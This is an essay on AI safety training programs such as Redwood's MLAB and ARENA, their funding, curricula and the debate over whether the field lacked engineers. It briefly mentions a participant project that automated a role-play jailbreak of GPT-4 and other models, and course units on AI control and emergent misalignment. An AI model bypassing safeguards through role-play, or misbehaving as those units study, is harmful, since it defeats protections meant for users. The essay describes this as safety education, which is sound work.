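Open Philanthropy also made two grants, totaling $284,629, to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for a student research program at Harvard and MIT. The bootcamps were meant to teach machine-learning skills to people who wanted to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy classified both grants, and its later ones to ARENA, as building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks rather than as AI research.

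Redwood received about 15 times as much as the five ARENA grants combined. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totaling $9.42 million in 2021, another $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million after that. All of it was general support for an organization doing alignment research. Redwood could spend it on engineers, researchers or its own bootcamp, so the grants don't show which of these the funder thought scarcest.

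### Grants for retraining, and the reasons behind them

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported 327 grants over the previous 16 months, worth about $12 million. One person received $8,720 to practice machine-learning engineering for three and a half months. Another received $43,600 to study research and engineering for seven months, and a third received $33,000 to prepare for "an engineering or research role".

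The fund paid for other kinds of retraining too. It gave one person $4,400 to study infrabayesianism, a mathematical approach to reasoning under uncertainty, and gave another person $60,000 to move from academic philosophy into alignment research. Most entries in the report are a single line with no explanation, but they show that the fund was willing to support many routes into the field, including engineering.

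One of the fund's few longer explanations is for a grant to Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 in early 2023 for six months of independent research into how a type of AI model works. A reference had placed Bloom among the top three participants in ARENA. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, encouraged Bloom to apply for research engineering jobs at safety organizations such as Redwood, Conjecture and Ought, but thought that probably none would hire him because the jobs were "quite competitive".

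Larsen's forecast counts against any loose version of the claim. If one of ARENA's best participants would probably not find an engineering job at a safety organization, the field wasn't short of people who had learned the basics well, though it may still have been short of the exceptional engineers Jones wanted. The forecast was about only one person, and employers might have been keener than Larsen expected, but he had good reason to get it right because the case for the grant partly depended on it.

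The reasons for two other grants suggest a lack of supervision. One of these grants gave $316,000 to the mentoring fellowship now called MATS. Bergal and colleagues wrote that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research when the program began, and that the program generally attracted many more qualified applicants than it had places.

The second grant, reported by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *December 2021*, gave Philip Thomas, a professor, $250,000 to employ an engineer for a year to build a library of safer machine-learning algorithms. The biggest worry was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring and managing research engineers, so the money might not lead to productive work. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, and the organization administering it helped him with hiring and management.

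The two funders were not independent of each other. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Asya Bergal. Gleave, whose career guide many people relied on, had evaluated grants for the fund in 2021.

At the end of 2022, when less money was available for projects of this kind, the fund raised its standard for grants. Bergal estimated that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed the new standard. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications in the period to April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that it accepted 19.3% over the next 11 months. For people hoping to work independently, though not necessarily for Anthropic, funding may have been a tighter limit than talent that year.

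Funders have more to spend now. *Closing the LTFF*, the fund managers' announcement that they are shutting it down, reports that other funders have set up large programs of career transition grants, and that several are working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The manager who wrote it didn't think a shortage of hours for evaluating applications was the main obstacle to spending this money well. He was more concerned with whether the AI safety community could notice and act on important considerations that others had underrated. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which invites fellows to join the team as junior grantmakers and help it found new organizations.

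### What 80,000 Hours tells engineers in 2026

80,000 Hours' main advice for people who want to do this work is *AI safety technical research*, which updates the 2023 review but keeps most of its text. It says strong software engineers can apply now for contributor roles in empirical research, even without a background in machine learning. It advises everyone else to first become a really good engineer, preferably at a large technology company or a promising startup. To learn machine learning, it suggests replicating papers or taking an in-depth course, and it recommends ARENA as a strong foundation for both research and engineering.

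Jones's test still appears, now credited to "one hiring manager at Anthropic". One passage gives it roughly as he wrote it. Another requires a complex new feature or a very serious bug, which is harder than anything he proposed. The word "serious" disappeared from the test in February 2022 and has since returned as "very serious". Neither change came with new evidence about whom Anthropic would hire.

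80,000 Hours still thinks research lead roles are probably higher in impact. It says the field strongly needs both skilled researchers and skilled engineers, but that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get and some people will need several years to build up their skills. Its 2026 article on overlooked roles also describes research management as a substantial bottleneck. An engineer who is good enough for the work may therefore still have to wait until someone is free to manage them. In a podcast episode recorded in May 2026, 80,000 Hours also discussed whether AI would take the jobs it recommends and which skills were still worth learning, but it addressed anyone choosing a career rather than engineers in particular.

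## What the new training programs taught

ARENA took part of its curriculum from a course that Redwood Research ran twice in 2022. Both are bootcamps, meaning full-time courses of a few weeks built around programming exercises. In a fellowship such as MATS, newcomers instead spend some months doing research under a mentor.

### Redwood's bootcamp

On November 3, 2021, almost three weeks before Jones's post, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure invited applications for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB. They wanted to teach modern machine-learning engineering to people interested in alignment. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the course with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy, where Shlegeris had been a student.

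Twenty-eight people took part in the first run, in Berkeley in January 2022. According to Redwood's call for the second run, they programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five days a week with an optional sixth, and also had daily lectures and readings.

In the first week, participants used PyTorch to write a program that draws images of three-dimensional scenes. They then rebuilt ResNet, an image-recognition network, layer by layer, and wrote a simple clone of part of PyTorch. In the second week, they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and trained them further on new tasks. The third week covered splitting a model across several processors, reinforcement learning, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. An optional fourth week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers. The original plan was narrower and did not include any mention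 of reinforcement learning or interpretability.

Only one day in the first three weeks, an optional one, dealt directly with an alignment problem. It covered "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to get a model's answers to reflect the information stored in it. Some participants were surprised that the main curriculum didn't include more about alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. He thought the best curriculum for machine-learning work outside Redwood would not be very different.

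Shlegeris also wanted participants to write small pieces of code in a carefully planned order. They would find out whether they had got something right much sooner than if they read papers or tried to replicate whole papers at once, as other people might have had them do.

MLAB required applicants to be strong programmers already and to know about a year's worth of university mathematics. It therefore taught them what Gleave called machine-learning implementation, rather than trying to produce the great software engineers Jones was looking for. Some of the material came close to Jones's requirements, especially the clone of PyTorch, the material on using several processors, and an optional day on programming GPUs directly.

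Redwood Research ran MLAB again in August 2022, with room for about 40 people and a curriculum that covered more interpretability than the first time. It has no plans for a third run but lets people request the curriculum.

### Where the material went next

Other organizers soon taught from Redwood's exercises. Barnard, Hardie and colleagues based a camp in Cambridge, England, on the first two weeks of MLAB and ran it from January 2 to 10, 2023. It was for people with little or no machine learning experience, who worked through the exercises at their own pace while mentors answered questions.

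That spring, organizers expanded the second Cambridge run to two weeks, with weekdays spent programming. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* asked for familiarity with Python and basic linear algebra, plus 12 to 24 hours of preparation, a much lower bar than Redwood's. The course, which Redwood had written for strong programmers, was now introducing first-year undergraduates to the subject alongside experienced software engineers.

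ARENA also drew on MLAB. O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on its second run in 2023, said the curriculum combined Redwood's material with a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and feedback from ARENA's first run. Other programs borrowed from ARENA. Neel Nanda's group at MATS used its exercises in 2023, and 6 of the 15 participants ranked them among their three most helpful resources. TARA (2026), a part-time program in the Asia-Pacific region, spreads the ARENA curriculum over 14 weeks so participants can keep their jobs.

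Many of the coding courses founded from 2022 on derive from the one that Shlegeris and Ruggeri designed, so there were fewer independent decisions about what newcomers should learn than there were courses.

ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0* says that its bootcamp for beginners took inspiration from MLAB and ARENA, which both focus mainly on engineering, but added many more workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual questions. A participant's account, *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, describes a ten-day program with activities from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on most days. Participants worked through simplified ARENA exercises, read about and discussed the risks of AI and possible solutions, and spent half a day reviewing research literature in groups.

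### ARENA week by week

ARENA now runs for five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organizations. ARENA (2026) listed the current topics in its call for applications for the ninth run, planned for October 5 to November 6, 2026.

The first week is optional, though all but two participants took it in the summer of 2026. Participants spend it learning PyTorch, building image-recognition networks, and writing their own version of backpropagation, the method for calculating how each of a network's weights should change to reduce its errors.

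The second week covers interpretability and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Participants build a transformer, then repeat well-known experiments on one. For example, they give GPT-2 an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model tends to complete it with "Mary", and participants trace which of its parts pick out the right name.

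In the third week, participants study reinforcement learning. They program agents that learn simple games by trial and error, then apply similar methods to language models. One of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.

The fourth week covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Participants choose a danger to test for, write a set of multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, and run it on current models using Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build AI agents and can study AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to.

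Participants spend the last week on a project of their own. ARENA strongly encourages them to replicate a research paper and, if possible, extend it, but it also supports other well-defined projects. In 2023 one group studied why an AI system that had learned to solve mazes pursued the wrong goal in new ones. Another group automated a method of bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and two other language models by having the models play a character, and tested it on 43 kinds of misuse.

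### One exercise: building GPT-2

Working in pairs, participants build step by step the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

The first step turns text into numbers. The model has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The code looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token, then adds to it a second list of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position in the sentence. For "The dog chased the ball", with one token per word, the result is a table with five rows and 768 columns. Every later step reads from this table and adds to it. *Build a transformer*, a study-group guide to the exercise from arena-in-12-weeks, describes the table as a shared whiteboard.

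The next step, attention, lets each word draw on the words before it, and it is the hardest to get right. From each row the code calculates three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then scores how relevant word j is to word i:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √64

Five words give 25 scores. In ten of them a word is looking at a later word. The model mustn't use those, because it is learning to predict what comes next, so the code sets them to minus infinity. It then turns the scores in each row into weights that add up to 1:

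a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The ten forbidden scores become weights of zero. The output for word i is the average of the values v_j, weighted by a_ij. GPT-2 does this 12 times in parallel in each of its 12 layers, so it calculates 144 tables of weights for each sentence.

After attention, each layer passes every row through a small ordinary network. At the end the code converts each row into 50,257 scores, one for each token that might come next.

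The pair spends most of the day finding and fixing small mistakes. If they make the weights sum to 1 down the columns instead of along the rows, the table still has the right shape and Python reports no error, but every later number is wrong. ARENA supplies tests that check each piece of code for mistakes like this. The pair can also load OpenAI's published weights into the finished program, which will make the same predictions as the original GPT-2 if the code is right.

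Participants then train a transformer. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has an error of about 10.8, so the error should start near that number and fall during training. Finally, participants write code that generates text by choosing a token from the model's scores at each step. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, so they also try ways of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

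One participant in ARENA's eighth run said the day spent building GPT-2 felt like months of learning in a few hours. ARENA asked the 26 people who finished that run how confident they were that they could build a simple one-layer transformer from scratch. Their average answer rose from 6.6 out of 10 before the course to 9.2 after. Participants rated themselves, but the task is specific enough that they probably had a fair idea of whether they could do it.

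The pair writes a lot of code in this exercise but makes almost no research decisions, because someone else has already chosen the question, the method and the order of the steps. ARENA has explained that whoever writes material of this kind first replicates a piece of research, notes which ideas were needed to write each bit of code, and then splits the work into exercises that test one idea at a time.

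### Pairs, teaching assistants and the coding test

In pair programming, two people work on the same code, usually with one typing while the other checks and suggests. ARENA changes the pairs during the course. Each evening, participants fill in a two-minute form about the day's session, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with people they work well with. A pair that gets stuck can ask a teaching assistant for help through a messaging app. Participants in the eighth run disagreed about pair programming more than about anything else, although most liked it and many called it the best format for the material.

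People apply to ARENA in three steps: a form, a coding test and an online interview. In its account of its seventh run, ARENA described the test as "Leetcode-style", meaning that it resembled the short programming puzzles on LeetCode, a website people use to practice for software job interviews. Applicants had ten days in November 2025 to take the test, and about two and a half weeks for the next run. ARENA keeps the details of its selection process private, partly so that applicants can't game it.

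A test like this measures whether someone can turn a clearly stated problem into correct code, which suits four weeks of exercises. It doesn't measure whether they would choose a worthwhile experiment. ARENA may learn something about that from the form and the interview, since it also looks for people who understand how they might best contribute to AI safety. Its other main criterion is how likely an applicant is to work on safety rather than on AI in general, because, as ARENA acknowledges, the skills it teaches are useful for both.

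The people the program admits have changed. In autumn 2024, 10 of the 33 participants had worked as software engineers at top companies for more than four years. In summer 2026, only 4 of the 26 had worked as software engineers for more than a year, while 12 had or were pursuing doctorates, in subjects including epidemiology and particle physics. The 2026 group looks less like the experienced engineers Jones wanted to hire and more like researchers learning to code for machine learning.

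### How the hours divide

None of these programs has published a full breakdown of how participants spend their time, so the table gives rough estimates in working days, based on the programs' timetables.

| Program | Set exercises | Reading and argument about risk | Own project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, January 2022 | 15 days, plus optional extras | 1 optional day, plus conversations with researchers | Up to 5 optional days |
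| ARENA 2.0, May–June 2023 | 24 days | Reading groups, length unknown | About 6 days |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 19 to 19.5 days | 0.5 to 1 day, plus talks | Up to 5 days |
| ARBOx2, a short version of ARENA | 7 days | None listed | 3 days |

ARENA 8.0 spent a little over three-quarters of its 25 days on set exercises, a fifth on a project, and a few percent on what makes AI dangerous and how a person might help. This last part took place on the first day of the evaluations week, when participants worked out which threats to test for and spent an afternoon on how their own work might reduce the risk.

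Former ARENA participants give different estimates of the daily workload. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by a graduate, puts pair programming at six to seven hours a day. Another former participant described a day that ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., starting with a lecture, and estimated the total working time at 5.5 to 6.5 hours. At five to seven hours of programming a day, the exercises in ARENA 8.0 take about 100 to 135 hours. The first three weeks of MLAB take 120 hours, so the two courses require a similar amount of coding even though ARENA lasts longer.

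Guest talks add something to the middle column. ARENA 8.0 had nine, and some of the speakers gave advice on finding a job. Reading and argument would still have taken up less than a tenth of the course even if every talk had lasted an hour and dealt only with risk.

These figures leave out meals, but several of the same participants said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Most people also arrive with some knowledge of the arguments, because ARENA advertises mainly to people who already follow AI safety and selects for engagement with it. The timetable reflects what ARENA thinks these people still lack, so it doesn't show that the organizers consider the arguments unimportant.

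The last column is probably too generous. ARENA 8.0's project week was also its careers week, when participants attended talks on the job market and met former participants. Also, anyone who replicates a paper is working on another researcher's question. On the other hand, that run included a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance at a short research project. Participants can also choose among exercises later in the interpretability week, although they choose a topic rather than a research question.

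### From training at scale to alignment science

ARENA's second run, in May and June 2023, lasted six weeks and included a four-day chapter called "Training at Scale". It covered GPUs and ways of dividing training among many of them, the kind of engineering that had made large models so hard to experiment on. Participants gave the chapter's structure a median rating of 5 out of 10, the lowest of the four chapters. They complained that the existing software libraries they used hid the details they needed to understand.

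O'Rourke and McDougall decided to break up the chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere. The topics listed for the ninth run don't include splitting a model or its training across several machines. ARENA still has people practice numerical programming, but it has largely stopped teaching distributed systems, so it can't have done much about one of the gaps Jones saw in applicants' skills.

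ARENA also dropped one of its original aims. In 2023 it wanted participants to form their own views of the different approaches to alignment, and it held reading groups to help them do so. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that the groups were not well organized and planned a set reading list for the next run. By the autumn of 2024, ARENA's stated goals were to find good participants, teach them technical skills, bring them into the AI safety community and speed up their careers. They no longer included helping participants form views on alignment approaches. The required readings ARENA describes today are meant to prepare people for the coding exercises.

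ARENA added its week on evaluations in the fourth run, in September and October 2024. It said that evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and that it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. The first version had bugs in its code. After feedback from the course, the organizers also decided to spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on building agents and the software that runs evaluations.

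By 2026 the evaluations week was working better, but participants in the eighth run said its exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted to know what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and when a difference is statistically significant. This week is the part of the set curriculum closest to experiment design, and an automatic test can't easily check whether an experiment is well designed. Participants also estimated that they could have learned the week's content on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning.

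The structure of ARENA's course then barely changed for more than a year. After the sixth run, in the autumn of 2025, ARENA reported that almost a third of participants had found the course too short, mainly because they wanted two weeks of interpretability or more time for their projects, but it kept the same five weeks.

The biggest expansion of the material came in early 2026, just after the seventh run. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote a chapter on alignment science, the experimental study of how and why models misbehave, with five sets of exercises. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that probe other models for bad behavior. The other three cover how to explain apparent misbehavior, how to interpret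 models that reason step by step before answering, and which steps in that reasoning most affect the answer. ARENA also added material on AI control and several new interpretability techniques.

This brought the exercises closer to current safety research, but participants got no extra time, so the expansion mostly gave each of them a wider choice of exercises. Each set in the new chapter takes one or two days, so all five would take one to two working weeks. ARENA put alignment science into the existing week on transformers and interpretability, which was already full. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) counted 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter alone. Several participants in the eighth run found the pace of that week too intense, and some got through only about half of the intended material.

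Interpretability has kept its large share of the ARENA course despite an early plan to reduce it. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall thought that the course should be more balanced, and that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. They planned to add more material on other approaches, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check). Three years later, scalable oversight was one of the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add. One participant also wondered whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on interpretability because the industry's priorities were shifting.

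### Requests for teaching on coding agents

Another of the most frequent requests in the summer of 2026 was for teaching on "agentic coding workflows", or how to work with coding agents. ARENA said it would weigh the requests against its existing commitments, and it has not announced a unit on the topic.

A MATS research manager, formerly an ARENA participant and teaching assistant, had already made a similar suggestion in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Safety researchers direct their own coding, with the help of language models, and have to design experiments and set up their own computing. But ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained and have one correct answer. Participants mostly use the training settings they are given, because there isn't time to tune them, and they get little practice in cleaning data or choosing GPUs.

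The proposal would make ARENA's existing exercises an entry requirement. Participants would spend an introductory week on practical research engineering, including the use of coding agents, and then do four one-week projects. One option for the last project was to contribute to open-source software with its maintainers. Nothing in the current course resembles Jones's test for applicants, but this option would come close.

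James Hindmarch, who leads the program, liked the idea of week-long projects but thought they should be a separate program. He replied that people generally struggle to get through ARENA's material on their own, so a course that required it might have trouble finding applicants. Many programs also already had newcomers do research, while fewer taught them the technical skills. His reply is persuasive about the one-week projects but less so about coding agents, because ARENA could teach people to use them without giving up its exercises.

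When ARENA advertised its ninth run, it said the structure would stay broadly the same. It mentioned AI help with coding or study only in describing the optional first week, where participants would learn about "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning". ARENA (2025) used the same words in its call for the seventh run. The wording is probably left over from an older version, and the teaching assistants may well cover newer tools in person.

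## Whether the claim caused the coding-heavy courses

The order of events shows that Jones's post did not lead to the first engineering bootcamp, although the two appeared within weeks of each other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2021 | Redwood explains in a public question session how it plans to grow |
| November 3, 2021 | Redwood and Lightcone announce MLAB |
| November 15, 2021 | Applications for MLAB close |
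| November 23, 2021 | Jones publishes his post |
| January 2022 | The first MLAB takes place |
| April 24, 2022 | Callum McDougall, later ARENA's founder, asks how to train more engineers |

Demand for ML engineering training existed before Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure had planned a course to bring about 20 people up to date with "modern ML engineering", and about 500 had already applied. Redwood made room for 30. In the comments on Jones's post, some of those it turned away soon discussed a remote, self-taught version, and one set up a chat group to organize it.

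The dates rule out only the published post as a cause. Jones had been talking to other safety organizations, and Redwood's staff may have heard the claim from him in private, or made it to him. OpenAI had also complained of a bottleneck in researchers and engineers a year earlier. Still, it is more likely that Jones and Redwood were both responding to the same change in how safety research worked. During Redwood Research's (2021) question session, someone asked what it would take for the field to employ a thousand machine-learning researchers and engineers. Nate Thomas, who answered for Redwood, said it planned to collect project ideas from alignment researchers across the field and hire researchers and engineers to help carry them out. An organization that gets many of its ideas from outside needs a lot of people to carry them out, regardless of which staff Anthropic is short of.

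Redwood Research also used the course to recruit. In its call for the second MLAB, it reported that it had hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run, and that a fourth participant had declined an offer. About two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start a job right away, so perhaps nine or ten were free to accept an offer, and Redwood made four. But Buck Shlegeris thought the course would also be a good use of time for many people who intended to do theoretical alignment research, which suggests that producing engineers wasn't its only purpose.

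### From a shortage of engineers to ARENA

The claim is more likely to explain ARENA. Five months after Jones's post, *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment* (McDougall, 2022) announced a survey for a Cambridge effective altruism group that was interested in "the demand for engineering skills in alignment" and in how to increase the supply. The group thought it could either recruit experienced engineers or help undergraduates and others learn the skills, and the survey was about the second option. McDougall didn't mention Jones, and he invited employers to describe the skills they looked for, so he was partly checking whether the need was real. But he clearly started from the idea that alignment needed more engineers.

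ARENA's full name, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, also reflects that idea. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) wrote in their call for the third run, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, that the program's mission was to prepare people for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. They probably wouldn't have chosen this name and mission unless they thought the field needed such people.

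O'Rourke and McDougall used "bottleneck" in a different sense from Jones, though. In their report on the second run, they called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". They were describing what holds back applicants, while Jones meant what held back Anthropic. If employers reject everyone who can't code, a lack of coding experience will hold applicants back even when there are more engineers than jobs. O'Rourke and McDougall knew that jobs at the top safety laboratories were rare and highly competitive, but thought there was enough demand to make the course worthwhile.

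The organizers had some evidence for this. Right after the second run, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA whether any participants might suit them. Asking takes a recruiter very little effort, but it would have encouraged the organizers to continue. They also had a reason that didn't depend on a shortage. Participants said their undergraduate courses hadn't covered transformers, and people often found the material difficult to learn alone.

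In its 2024 call for the fourth run, ARENA promised the "skills, tools, and environment necessary for upskilling in ML engineering". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase to describe its July 2024 grant and its much larger grant in January 2025. The funder probably took the wording from ARENA. It evidently accepted ARENA's account of the program's purpose, but the grant descriptions aren't independent evidence that the field lacked engineers.

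### Research had become experimental

People who wanted to experiment on language models would have needed to program even if nobody had called engineers scarce. A course from the same period shows what organizers might teach if that were their only reason. Machine Learning Safety Scholars ran remotely for nine weeks in the summer of 2022 and paid undergraduates $4,500 each. Its stated aim was to prepare them for empirical safety research, and did not mention engineering jobs. Students spent five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, three on safety, and one on a project. They had to know Python or be able to learn it quickly.

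This course spent a third of its time on safety, whereas MLAB spent one optional day on it. The move to experiments therefore explains why newcomers had to learn machine learning, but not why Redwood taught them so little else. That choice had more to do with Shlegeris's view of the order in which people should learn.

ARENA's choice of topics also fits this explanation better than it fits Jones's claim. Anyone designing a course to relieve the shortage Jones described would have kept the chapter on engineering very large models, but ARENA broke it up after the course's second run. The immediate reason was poor ratings from participants, but ARENA could have rewritten the chapter. Instead, it expanded interpretability and later added evaluations and alignment science.

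In ARENA's guide to making its course material, McDougall says a good set of exercises should usually cover an active area of research, teach ideas and coding together, and not need too much computing power. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for finding which parts of a model produce an answer, partly because few people were still working on it. The limit on computing power also makes it hard to teach most of the daily work of Jones's colleagues. ARENA chose topics based more on what researchers were studying, and what participants had the computing power to run, than on the skills Anthropic was trying to hire for.

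### Code is easier to teach and test

A computer can check the answer to a programming exercise, but judging whether someone has chosen a good research question is much harder. ARENA's organizers had a similar problem in 2023 with the goal they later dropped, helping participants form their own views on alignment. They found it hard to measure success because there was no "correct" belief to test for. They also wanted to assess final projects for originality and depth of understanding, but didn't yet have a method.

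Ease of teaching also affected the choice of topics. O'Rourke and McDougall explained that interpretability took up so much of the course because it gives quick feedback, has many open problems, and requires little prior knowledge or computing power. These reasons apply whether or not engineers are scarce.

Coding also makes it easier to choose participants, since Redwood and ARENA could both test applicants online. Programs can screen for research skill too. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, an analysis of applications to MATS, describes a selection process in which a language model scored empirical applicants on research skills, technical execution and soft skills. About 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. This kind of process works for a fellowship partly because its mentors can judge applicants in their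 own areas. MATS also concluded from its employer interviews that fast experimenters are easier to identify and train than people who find new research directions.

Coding courses may also survive because a place on one signals ability to other programs, in which case they could remain popular long after the field has enough engineers. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a MATS research manager, describes this signal as ARENA's main benefit to the field. Many participants had already done safety research. At least four people from ARBOx, ARENA's two-week offshoot, had gone on to selective fellowships, but the manager suspected they would have had a very good chance without it. James Hindmarch replied that ARENA had looked at applicants near the cutoff and found that attending made a difference, though he conceded that signaling could explain this too.

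Both of them were arguing about what helps a future researcher, and neither used the number of vacancies for engineers to defend or attack the course.

### Cheap copies and ordinary jobs

Once Redwood had written its exercises, other organizers could teach from them with little extra work. By late 2023, more than 300 people had joined an online group for studying ARENA's material, and its site had received over 2,800 visitors. O'Rourke and McDougall had heard from people in Southeast Asia, and several in Europe, who were interested in running similar programs. Finnish organizers later ran a bootcamp with five weeks of remote study of ARENA's curriculum and one week of in-person research, which they describe in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*.

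Copying explains why the courses look so alike, but not why organizers chose coding in the first place. A reading list is even easier to copy, and reading groups don't need GPUs or teaching assistants who can debug a transformer.

Another possible attraction is that graduates who don't find work in AI safety can take ordinary engineering jobs. This may well have reassured some applicants, but the organizers treated it as a risk. ARENA tries to screen out people who would go into general AI development, and Redwood said its selection would strongly favor people with plans to work on alignment or otherwise improve the future. In 2023 ARENA put off teaching several new topics, partly out of concern that good public material on them could help people build more capable AI. Organizers with that worry are unlikely to have chosen coding because it led to jobs in the AI industry.

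### What happened to the other programs

MATS is the clearest evidence that the claim did not come to dominate the field. If it had, programs built on reading, mentorship or theory should have shrunk or turned into coding courses. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the program's fifth run had 63 participants and 20 mentors, and MATS found that 38% of participants valued mentorship most. By the time of the proposal to change ARENA, MATS was taking more than 200 people a year, compared with about 75 at ARENA, and offered a theory track alongside its empirical and policy tracks.

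The growth of MATS shows that the field was willing to expand supervised research faster than ARENA, its best-known engineering course. It doesn't show that newcomers lost interest in programming, since much of the research at MATS involves code and some ARENA graduates go on to MATS.

The introductory reading course also survived, although its content changed. Some evidence comes from the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), a theoretical researcher's critique of the field. In a reply, MATS listed AI Safety Fundamentals, as the course was then known, as the third-largest source of applicants in its latest round, after personal recommendations and posts on X. Another commenter complained that BlueDot had entirely dropped the course's module on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, and thought BlueDot was steering people toward the laboratories'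 empirical teams.

BlueDot had moved closer to the engineering programs. It was due to host an online version of ARENA in early 2024, and it opens its guide for graduates who are experienced programmers by saying it thinks AI safety "needs excellent software engineers". The claim could have influenced this shift, but a course that tries to keep up with the field would also have changed as more of the research became experimental.

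AI Safety Camp, in which volunteers work together on research projects, came closer to closing. Its ninth edition had 130 participants and 26 projects on subjects from agent foundations to copyright litigation, but the organizers said they would not run a tenth without more funding. People still wanted to take part, but the camp lacked money. Money was also tight for engineering courses, though funders may have preferred them. ARENA had found its six-week second run expensive, cut the third to four weeks, and planned for only 10 to 15 participants in person. AI Safety Camp did continue, and the person who had proposed changing ARENA later led a project there.

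Programs centered on theory are harder to track. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, was still running at the end of 2024, when a commenter recommended it to a physics doctoral student who feared that MATS would lead to unimportant research. Iliad, a conference for mathematical and theoretical work on alignment, was new that year. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post wrote that the field was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches", but this was one person's impression, given without figures. Theory may have grown while its share of the field fell, and the removal of BlueDot's module suggests that at least some newcomers were hearing less about it.

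### Whether conceptual work lost out

Wentworth argued that most researchers in the field were choosing problems they could make progress on instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, realizes she has no way forward, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. He produces small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, even if his results have no bearing on the hardest problems. Wentworth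 also thought newcomers flinched from those problems before spending more than a few seconds on them.

He mainly blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He thought these clubs brought in fairly typical science and engineering students, while the hard problems required roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He had tried to make up the difference through training and concluded that nothing could replace years of study. He wanted to recruit physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

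Wentworth didn't blame Jones, engineering courses or the belief that engineers were scarce. Funders would reward Bob for visible results even if he were a research fellow who had never taken a bootcamp. Coding courses could make the problem worse by giving newcomers tools for one kind of research and a social circle that values it, but this extends Wentworth's argument, and he offered no evidence for it.

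MATS also disputed the facts in his account of recruitment. It replied that only about 20% of participants in roughly its last four programs had been undergraduates, and that working professionals made up about half of those it accepted. Student groups came sixth on its list of where applicants heard about the program. Another commenter proposed a different cause for the decline of agent foundations. The commenter said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had pioneered that research, and that when it "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless.

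Others thought the field had been right to change. One argued that alignment research became grounded only when people began experimenting on real models, and that the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to do so. Early theorists had relied on analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. A defender of theory replied that machine-learning researchers also assume unlimited computing power when they prove what neural networks can represent, and that studying a limiting case is normal in mathematics. This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't answer several commenters' objection that theorists get little feedback on whether they are working on the right problem. One commenter pointed out that theorists often disagree about what the hard problems are, so a person can also waste years by refusing to leave a doomed approach.

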